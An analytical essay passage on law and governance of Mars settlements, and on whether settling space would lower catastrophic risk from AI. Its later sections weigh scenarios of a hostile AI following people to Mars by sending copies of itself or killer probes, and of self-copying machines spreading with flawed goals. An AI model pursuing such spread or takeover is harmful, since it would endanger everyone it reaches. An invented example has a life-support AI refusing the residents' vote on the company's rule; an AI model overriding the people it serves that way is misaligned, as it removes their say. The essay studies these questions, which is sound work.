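Governments may find it easier to claim authority over a settlement than to enforce it. Scientific American's *Musk and Bezos Offer Humanity a Grim Future in Space Colonies* suggests that their only recourse might be to stop the supply ships, which could kill the residents, and that sanctions against the company on Earth probably wouldn't help. That view of sanctions seems too pessimistic for SpaceX today, because US federal agencies provided about a fifth of its revenue in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *The Secrets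 Revealed in SpaceX’s IPO Filing*. Sanctions would be less of a threat to a company that earned most of its money on Mars.

The treaty requires states to supervise private owners but does not specify what states should require of them. It does not limit how much of a settlement's life support one owner may control, and it gives residents no vote. Domestic law may not fill these gaps. OpenGlobalRights' *Toward multiplanetary existence?* notes that a US civil-rights provision NASA applies to its cooperative agreements protects people "in the United States".

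The treaty does not mention software either. It covers objects launched into space and their "component parts", which would include a computer shipped to Mars. Lawyers could argue about whether it also covers an AI model that a company in another country transmits to that computer by radio.

Cockell once wrote that children born in space would be "the first humans to be reared in cages". Their legal position is also less clear than a crew's, because Article VIII of the treaty refers to "personnel", a word that does not obviously describe a child. Zhu and Haqq-Misra (2025), in *Can a Referendum Solve Problems of Shared Sovereignty on Mars?*, read the article as covering the people who live in an installation, so the registering state would probably have jurisdiction over children born there. The treaty does not settle their nationality, whether they may vote, or who would pay for their journey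 if they wanted to leave.

Residents could seek self-government under the law of the supervising state, which is the only legal route until they are ready for independence, according to The Space Review. *The transformative value of liberating Mars* (2014) instead proposes that settlers become citizens of Mars and that nobody on Earth be allowed to control them or trade with them. This would end the owner's power over the AI, but it would also stop the settlers from buying medicines and computer chips from Earth.

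### A vote for more children

These questions could arise together in a single dispute. In an invented example, a Mars settlement has 1,140 residents and six air plants, each able to supply 240 adults. The life-support AI follows a rule that everyone must still be able to breathe if one plant fails, so it allows at most 5 × 240 = 1,200 residents. The company that founded the settlement owns the plants and wrote the rule.

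About 15 babies are born each year and five people die. By 500 votes to 400, the adults decide to aim for 30 births a year by offering larger flats and more fertility treatment. The population would then grow by 25 a year and pass 1,200 after 2.4 years. A seventh plant cannot arrive for four years, by which time there would be 1,240 residents. If each plant has a 5% chance of a long breakdown in any year, the chance of at least one in the 1.6 years between the population passing 1,200 and the new plant arriving is about 40%. The AI refuses to supply air to the new flats, and the company on Earth supports it.

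If couples had more children anyway, the AI's refusal would only crowd the same number of people into fewer rooms. To enforce the limit strictly, somebody would have to control pregnancies or deny air to a baby, and most people would find either worse than the risk of a breakdown.

A majority vote has the advantage that the people who decide will live with the result. But it can't bring a new plant sooner, and the 400 who voted against would face the same danger with nowhere else to go. Residents can reasonably vote on how much risk to accept, but not on how likely a plant is to fail.

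Zhu and Haqq-Misra, who foresee disputes over oxygen quotas on Mars, recommend agreeing in advance on the conditions under which a referendum will count. They prefer Canada's approach to Spain's. Canada passed a law on such votes after Quebec's 1995 referendum on independence failed by 1.16 percentage points, while Spain used police to suppress Catalonia's 2017 vote. The settlement's charter could, for example, require 60% support for a smaller safety margin. The vote for more children got 56%, so it would have failed under that rule, but the losers would have known the rule beforehand.

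If the owner made the decision, it could use the company's knowledge of the plants. But the company also has to supply each child for many years before she can work, so it might welcome the AI's answer for reasons unrelated to safety. Another owner could have the opposite interest. The Hindustan Times reports that part of Musk's pay at SpaceX depends on a permanent Mars colony of at least one million people. An owner with such a target might cut the safety margin to fit in more residents, even if those already there objected. Residents therefore need an arrangement that protects them in either dispute.

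An independent court could order the company to open the AI's data to outside engineers. The court would have more than two years to decide, so the communication delay would hardly matter. Suppose the engineers find that the rule counts a baby as an adult, because everyone was an adult when the founders wrote it. A child under four uses roughly a third of an adult's oxygen, so the 120 babies born in four years would use about the same amount as 40 adults. Allowing for 20 deaths, the settlement would need air for the equivalent of at most 1,160 adults, which is within the limit. The AI could have calculated this itself, but it had no authority to change the company's rule.

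The settlement would still need the seventh plant as the children grew up, so somebody would have to pay for it. A court could decide who, as courts routinely do in disputes over money, but it would need judges whose salaries didn't depend on the company and a way to enforce its rulings. If only the company could change the code, the AI would go on refusing after the company had lost the case. Local engineers should therefore be able to change the limit when the court orders it.

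Separate life-support systems would let the families who wanted more children move to their own section and accept a smaller margin. This fits Cockell's advice, but it would reduce the number of people the settlement could safely hold. With three plants in each section, either section could lose one and still supply 480 people, for a total of 960, which is 180 fewer than already live there. Pipes between the sections would restore the limit of 1,200, but each group would again depend on the other. *Disobedience in Outer Space* also warns that separate modules could encourage hostile factions.

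A vote on acceptable risk, with a court that can check the figures and order changes to the code, seems better for this settlement than the owner's control or separation. The company should advise, but its control of the air is a good reason not to give it the final say.

### Danger as a reason to cooperate

Danger could also lead settlements to cooperate. *Cooperative Sovereignty on Mars* (Ferguson and Haqq-Misra, 2026) assumes that settlements will be selfish and competitive, but argues that they will still have to work together to survive. A settlement in trouble can get help only if its neighbours listen on the same emergency channel and their air supplies fit its connectors. The paper would put such standards in a "Survival Layer" and leave economic and political matters to an "Operational Layer". One of its models is the International Telecommunication Union, which 20 European states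 founded in 1865 and which still sets standards for rival countries.

The history of radio also shows how slowly cooperation can come. In radio's early years, restrictions prevented Marconi's operators from communicating with operators outside the company, and governments held conferences from 1903 to 1912 to deal with this and other problems. Martian settlers might not have nine years to reach agreement. The argument also concerns relations between settlements, and shared standards would not prevent tyranny within them, since two tyrannical governments could easily agree on the size of an air hose. Compatible equipment would still help their residents, because a neighbouring settlement could take in people who wanted to leave.

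An impartial AI, with no relatives to favour or job to lose, could weaken a human tyrant. Suppose a manager orders the air cut off to a strike leader's room. A frightened technician might obey, but an AI with a fixed rule against this would refuse and record the order where every resident could read it.

Residents could test the AI's impartiality by sending it pairs of requests that differed only in the resident's name. If it treated both requests alike in 300 random pairs, they could be 95% confident that it discriminated in no more than 1% of such cases, provided it didn't recognise the test. This protection would last only until the manager gained the power to change the code. After that, the AI might cut off the air without the hesitation a technician would feel.

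### Could an AI be a member?

Residents of a settlement with very advanced AI might eventually have to consider whether the AI could suffer or had interests that mattered morally. If so, rewriting its goals or switching it off might wrong it, and the residents would need to limit their powers over it for its sake as well as their own. There is no agreed test for whether an AI has such interests.

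An AI could be protected without having a vote, just as children have rights before they can vote. If AIs could vote, anyone who made 901 copies of one could outvote the settlement's 900 adults. The humans would not be neutral judges of the AI's claims, because they would depend on its work to breathe.

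## Would settling space lower or raise the catastrophic risk from AI?

If an AI failure killed all 5,000 residents of a Mars settlement, more than 99.9999% of humanity would still be alive on Earth. Existential risks are far larger because they threaten to wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. Supporters of space settlement have long argued that a second home would protect the species from such risks. Whether it would help against a hostile AI depends on whether the AI could reach the settlement and whether the settlers could live without Earth.

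### The case for a second home

Elon Musk has urged people to "back up the hard drive" by settling Mars. In *Discounting, Buck-Passing, and Existential Risk Mitigation*, the philosopher Joseph Gottlieb (2022) develops this idea into an argument. A catastrophe can end humanity only if it reaches every group of people, and groups on different planets are less likely to suffer the same catastrophe than groups on one planet. A settlement elsewhere therefore makes it less likely that a single event will kill everyone.

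This argument gives great weight to a few survivors. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought a catastrophe that kills everybody would be very much worse than one that kills 99% of people, because it would also prevent all future generations from existing. But in a survey that Gottlieb cites, only about 23.5% of those who ranked peace best and extinction worst thought the difference between 99% of people dying and everybody dying was greater than the difference between peace and 99% dying. Anyone who cares mainly about people now alive has less reason to want a backup, since nearly all of them would die anyway.

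How much a Mars settlement would reduce the risk of human extinction depends on the cause of the catastrophe. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a catastrophe kills everyone on Earth (all numbers here are invented). If the cause were an asteroid, which would not touch Mars, an independent settlement might have only a 5% chance of dying out afterwards, so the chance of human extinction would be 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5%. If the cause were an AI that could reach Mars, the settlement might have a 95% chance of dying out, and the chance of extinction would be 9.5%. A settlement that needed supplies from Earth would die out whatever the cause, so the chance of extinction would stay at 10%.

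Asteroids and AI are not equally likely to cause a catastrophe, though. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gave rough estimates of the existential risks over the next century. The table combines three of them with invented chances that an independent settlement would also die out.

| Catastrophe on Earth | Ord's estimate | Chance that the settlement also dies | Reduction in the chance of losing both |
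|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1,000,000 | 5% | 0.0001 percentage points |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 | 30% | 2.3 percentage points |
| Hostile AI | 1 in 10 | 95% | 0.5 percentage points |

On these figures, the settlement's poor protection against AI reduces the overall risk about 5,000 times as much as its excellent protection against asteroids. A settlement helps most against a pandemic, because a flight of several months acts as a quarantine. Ord's estimates are one person's judgement and include permanent collapses as well as extinction, so the exact results are unreliable. But if AI is anywhere near as dangerous as he thinks, the case for a backup depends heavily on whether the settlement's chance of dying with Earth in an AI catastrophe is really 95%.

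### Could a hostile AI follow people to Mars?

The best-known objection to Musk's plan comes from Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. In 2012, Musk showed him around SpaceX and said that a Mars colony would let people escape dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people to Mars and destroy them there, according to a New York Times account that Gizmodo quotes. Musk invested in DeepMind soon afterwards, Business Insider reports.

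In the investor Peter Thiel's 2025 version of the story, reported by UnHerd (2025), Hassabis told Musk that "my AI will be able to follow you to Mars", and Musk went quiet. That sounds more like a boast than a condition. Both versions are secondhand, so the wording is uncertain, but in both Hassabis objects that AI could follow people to Mars. Hassabis is himself enthusiastic about space, and he believes that AI as capable as people could bring a "golden era" that includes exploring the galaxy, according to Fortune (2025).

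An AI could reach Mars by transmitting a copy of itself, if the settlement accepted the file and had computers powerful enough to run it. At 100 megabits per second, which a future laser link might achieve, a one-terabyte model would take about 22 hours to send. Distance would also provide no protection if the settlement's life support already depended on the same model as Earth's power stations and training had given every copy the same dangerous goal.

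Ord considers the risk from hostile AI almost completely shared between planets. *Space settlement and the time of perils*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes this, arguing that some people would settle space to get away from Earth's civilisation for religious or moral reasons, or to preserve humanity. They might refuse all messages, use their own AI to block intrusions, or give up modern technology. The essay concedes that a superintelligent AI might trick some of them into listening, but argues that only a few settlements would need to survive.

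Readers of the essay raised two good objections. One pointed out that an AI could send a killer probe, which is much easier to launch than a human colony. A sealed habitat would probably be an easier target for an AI that could already wipe out people on Earth, where they can breathe the air. Another reader doubted that anybody could live on another planet without technology at least as good as today's. This is a serious problem for settlers who give up computers to escape AI, because most designs for a Mars habitat need computers to control the air.

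The essay replies that an AI would need a strange set of motives to hunt down hermits. That may be true, but an AI that wanted all the raw materials in the solar system might kill them without caring about them. Distance would give the settlers months of warning, which would help only if they had some defence.

More settlements would reduce the risk of human extinction if each survived or died independently of the others. With ten settlements, each with a 95% chance of dying after an AI catastrophe on Earth, the chance that all ten died would be about 60%, and the overall risk of extinction would fall from 10% to 6%. But if the same AI could reach all ten by the same method, the overall risk would stay near 9.5%.

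The difference grows over time. If humanity faced a 10% chance of extinction every century, it would have a 35% chance of surviving ten centuries. A backup that reduced the danger to 9.5% a century would raise that chance to 37%, while one that reduced the danger to 0.5% would raise it to 95%. Settling space would therefore make humanity safe for the long term only if the worst dangers could not easily reach the settlements.

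### How many people could live without Earth?

A space settlement can serve as a backup for humanity only if it can survive after supplies from Earth stop. Two estimates of the minimum population of a Mars settlement, 22 and 110, have attracted attention, but each was calculated to answer a different question.

The lower figure comes from Arguello, Hammer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exploration of Mars Colonization with Agent-Based Modeling*. They simulated a mining colony in which each settler had a personality type and a mixture of two skills. Settlers worked in pairs, suffered accidents and became stressed. The researchers ran five 28-year simulations for each starting population. They called a colony stable if it always had at least ten people or recovered to ten within about 18 months.

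A colony that began with 22 people passed this test, but colonies of 26 and 38 failed. More people should not make a colony less stable, so chance probably had a large effect on the results, and 22 is not a reliable threshold. The colony was also an outpost that began with three years' food and received more every 18 months, sometimes with four new settlers, so the study did not test whether 22 people could live without Earth.

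Jean-Marc Salotti, an astronautics researcher in Bordeaux, told Live Science in *Just 22 people are needed to colonize Mars* that 22 people could not sustain an autonomous colony. His own earlier estimate was 110. He listed the work a settlement would need to do, from growing food to making solar cells and raising children, and compared the time it would take with the hours people would have.

Larger groups do better in Salotti's model because they can share much of the work. He assumed that each person in a group of 100 would spend about 1/25 as much time running an oxygen plant as someone living alone. Each person's construction time would fall to about a quarter, and the time spent picking fruit would hardly fall at all. At 110 people, the available hours just covered the work.

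Salotti calls this a rough estimate, and the published calculation appears to contain a mistake. It allows 41.7% of people's time for sleep, meals, washing and rest, then uses the same figure for the time left for work, which should be 58.3%. Correcting this would give the settlers 40% more working hours and bring the minimum well below 110. But the work may take much longer than he assumed, since nobody has made a solar cell or a spacesuit from Martian materials.

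His settlers also live without computers. They grow crops in sunlit greenhouses and filter water through natural materials, because complex equipment would take too much labour to replace. Settlers who wanted modern medicine and computing would need far more industry. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the most advanced computer chips. Thousands of suppliers contribute to one machine, which weighs about 180 tonnes, not much less than the 214 tonnes of cargo NASA plans to land for its entire Moon Base. Settlers could make simpler chips, but they would still need very pure materials, clean rooms and people who knew the process.

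Medicines present a similar problem. A settlement of 5,000 people would use tiny amounts of most drugs, but it would need hundreds of different ones. Each has its own ingredients and tests, and a small batch takes as many steps to make as a large one.

AI labour could reduce the number of people a settlement needs. Suppose, for illustration, that each person's share of the work halves whenever the population quadruples, and that 110 people are just enough to do it all. If AI and robots did half the work, about 28 people would be enough. If they did 90%, the same calculation gives about one person, so labour would no longer set the minimum population. The settlement would still need enough people to have healthy children over many generations. Frédéric Marin and Camille Beluffi simulated a starship carrying generations of travellers and found that it should start with at least 98 people.

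A settlement that relied on AI and robots would also need the industry that Salotti left out, to make chips, motors and sensors. If it imported these parts instead, it would solve its shortage of people by depending on Earth. If the supply ships stopped when it had five times as many computers as it needed, and 5% of the remaining computers failed each year, it would have too few to survive after about 31 years.

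An AI that could run a complete chip industry could solve that problem. But it would probably be as capable as the AI the settlement was meant to escape, and the settlers would depend on it for everything. They would be safe from a hostile AI on Earth only if their own AI was trustworthy. If people knew how to make a trustworthy AI, they could use the same knowledge to make Earth safer.

Partial independence still has some value. A commenter on the forum essay notes that a settlement could wait out a nuclear winter or pandemic and then send people back to Earth. This might require only a few years of supplies and a working ship. Waiting would be much less useful after an AI catastrophe, because a hostile AI might still control Earth when the settlers returned.

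### Would settlements create new dangers?

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that large-scale settlement of space would itself threaten humanity. *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* (Gottlieb, 2023) summarises his reasons. Settlement could cause wars and give people the means to steer asteroids towards Earth. It could weaken the restraints on dangerous technology, make totalitarian rule more likely and split humanity into groups that regard each other as alien. It might also lead to hazardous inventions that nobody has thought of yet.

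Perkovich (2022), in a review of the book, quotes Deudney's support for space activities that help with nuclear security and environmental protection. But for the foreseeable future, Deudney writes, "our best strategy is to stay home" and put the planet in better order. *Not so dark skies*, a rebuttal in The Space Review, interprets this as a wait of at least several centuries.

Artificial superintelligence is one of his examples of a technology that settlers might develop with fewer restraints. Gottlieb finds this a curious choice because settlers would know that a hostile AI would threaten people on every planet, including their own, and so would have no reason to relax the rules. He also expects superintelligence, if anybody builds it, to arrive before or alongside large settlements, so settlers would have little new danger to introduce.

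His point about timing is strong, but his other point is weaker. People often take risks that fall on everyone when they get most of the benefit themselves. A settlement short of workers would have more to gain from powerful AI than a city on Earth, and inspectors might need most of a year to get there. Settlers could understand the danger and still decide they needed the labour.

Gottlieb's reply on asteroids is more convincing. Equipment that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it, and settlement would put that equipment in more hands. Settlement would also let people launch deflection missions from several places and reach threatening asteroids sooner. Deudney has to show that the increase in deliberate strikes would exceed the decrease in natural ones. But natural impacts are so rare that even a very small chance of a deliberate strike could outweigh the benefit.

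The philosopher Émile Torres argues in *Why we should think twice about colonizing space* (2018) that settling the universe could raise the chance of human annihilation through war. Distant colonies would develop different bodies, beliefs and interests. No common government could police them, and each might have weapons able to destroy another. A colony that couldn't tell what its neighbours were planning might strike first.

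Torres's argument depends on distance, so it is a better reason for caution about interstellar colonies than about a settlement on Mars this century. Gottlieb uses an estimate by Kevin Kohler, who studied the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires and thinks a government can function if its messages take up to about three months each way and its armies up to about six. A ship can reach Mars in roughly six months once a launch window opens, so Mars is near the limit for troops but well within it for messages. A message would take at least 4.2 years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun, so no government could rule both systems.

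In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković (2019) calls Torres's picture of conflict largely flawed and fears that such scepticism will delay or prevent human flourishing in space. The forum essay adds that war between distant planets would be difficult and often pointless, since they would have little to fight over. That seems right for settlements that hardly trade or talk, but not for one that still depended on Earth for chips or whose owner on Earth controlled its air supply.

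None of these writers can say how likely the new dangers are, but a calculation shows how likely they would have to be to cancel the benefit. Ten independent settlements reduced the chance of losing humanity to AI by four percentage points, from 10% to 6%. If each had a 0.4% chance of starting something that killed everyone on every planet, their combined chance of almost 4% would cancel nearly all of that gain. One settlement reduced the risk by only half a point, so a chance of about 0.6% would cancel its benefit. Nobody can estimate such small probabilities well enough to say whether the total risk would rise or fall.

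### Sending machines instead of people

In *The End of Astronauts* (2022), the astrophysicist Donald Goldsmith and the astronomer Martin Rees argue that robots should do most of the work in space because they need no air or return journey, their abilities are improving quickly, and nobody mourns their loss. Goldsmith and Rees would leave human spaceflight mainly to adventurers who pay privately and accept the danger. Rees has also called it a delusion to expect an escape from Earth's problems in space.

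Their argument concerns cost and science, and on those grounds it gets stronger as AI improves. It does not address Musk's goal of preserving humanity, which a robot-run telescope on the Moon would not achieve. But robots could prepare a refuge before anybody moved in. They could build the air plants and run them for ten years while people on Earth found the faults, a far better test than would be possible if settlers went earlier.

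In *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then researchers at Oxford, describe how a civilisation could spread to millions of galaxies using uncrewed probes that copy themselves. Robots would take Mercury apart over a few decades and use the material to build solar collectors around the Sun. About six hours of the Sun's energy output could then launch probes towards every reachable galaxy.

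The plan is theoretical, and nobody has built a machine that can copy itself from raw rock. The speed comes from repeated doubling. If a factory and all its copies each built one new copy a year, there would be more than a million factories after 20 years and more than a billion after 30.

Automated expansion weakens the idea of space as a refuge from AI. An AI that could direct this kind of growth could reach a human settlement anywhere in the solar system, and might take the materials it needed without intending to hurt anyone. Who set the AI's goals before expansion began would also matter a great deal, because a mistake in them would be copied along with the factories. Such a mistake would be harder to contain than a fault in one habitat, which can kill the people inside it, because nobody could recall a billion self-copying machines.

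If the same machines reliably did what people wanted, they could also help by building thousands of habitats that shared no equipment, and settlers would not need to carry an industrial base. But people would first need to solve the problem of controlling AI, so they cannot use automated expansion to avoid it.

### What else could the same effort buy?

A government or donor that wanted to protect humanity would have to compare a settlement with the alternatives. Seth Baum and colleagues, who study global catastrophic risks, compared refuges in space with refuges underground or underwater on Earth. They concluded that, mainly because of cost, space refuges "are unlikely to be advantageous" if reducing catastrophic risk is the only goal.

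Gottlieb replies that a refuge on Earth might not survive a massive asteroid impact, and that launches are getting cheaper. By 2018, SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket had cut the cost of reaching low Earth orbit to $2,720 a kilogram, about a twentieth of the space shuttle's cost. If a settlement of 1,000 people needed 50 tonnes of equipment per person, launching it all would cost $136 billion at that price, or $500 million at the $10 a kilogram that SpaceX hopes to reach with Starship. Neither figure includes building the equipment or getting it from Earth orbit to Mars, so a settlement would still be expensive even if launches were cheap.

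A settlement might not take money away from safety. Ord suggests that space is inspiring enough to attract new funds and even increase the total spent on protecting humanity. That may be true of money, but talented engineers who work on a settlement can't work on safety at the same time. A government that believed it had a backup might also do less to protect Earth, although there is no evidence yet of how strong that effect would be.

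The long wait makes public funding harder to win. Gottlieb cites a survey in which people were willing to give up 45 lives a century from now to save one life today. Elected governments therefore have little reason to pay for a project that would mainly benefit people not yet born. He fears that, unless institutions change, the conditions that make settlement most likely will also make great suffering most likely. If the only sponsors were rulers or owners who could ignore voters, the settlers might get the kind of government that Cockell warns about.

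For AI, a refuge on Earth may be no better than one on Mars, because a hostile AI could reach both. The main alternative is to make an AI catastrophe less likely. In the first example, a settlement reduced the chance of losing humanity to AI from 10% to 9.5%. Any safety measure that cut the danger on Earth by one-twentieth would do as much for humanity's survival, and it would also protect the people already here. On average, it would save 40 million lives (0.5% of eight billion people), while the settlement would save 25 (0.5% of its 5,000 residents).

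Better testing of AI systems or slower development could reduce the danger as much as a settlement would. A year's delay would do so if it gave researchers time to remove a twentieth of the danger, but nobody knows whether it would. The delay could be wasted, or could let less careful developers catch up. As Gottlieb points out, a well-behaved superintelligence might also help prevent other catastrophes, so waiting has its own risks. Even so, researchers could use the time immediately, while a settlement would not protect anybody until it could survive without Earth.

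Gottlieb cites an estimate that a Mars settlement would need at least a century before it could feed a million people. If AI that outperforms most professionals arrives between 2030 and 2050, much of the risk may come before any settlement is independent. If seven of the ten percentage points of risk fall before independence and three after, a settlement could reduce only the last three, and the chance of losing humanity would fall from 10% to 9.85%. A measure on Earth could achieve the same reduction by removing 1.5% of the total risk.

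Gottlieb (2019), in *Space Colonization and Existential Risk*, argues against waiting, since "you do not buy health insurance only when death is at your door". This is a good reason to start early on protection against asteroids, nuclear war and pandemics, which could happen at any time. The argument is weaker for AI, because a settlement would begin to offer protection only after a century and might not protect against AI at all. Gottlieb's later work allows for waiting until people are wiser or have better technology. A century's delay would use only a ten-millionth of the billion or so years that Earth should remain habitable, provided that humanity survived the century.

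Settlement and AI safety need not always compete, because research on life support that works without imports, simple backup controllers and ways for a crew to check an AI's advice would be useful on Earth as well as on Mars. But someone whose main aim is to reduce the danger from AI would do better to spend the next dollar on making AI safer on Earth, and to support settlement for its other benefits. This would change if a settlement could become independent within a few decades and had a much better than 5% chance of surviving a hostile AI, but nobody has shown how to achieve either.
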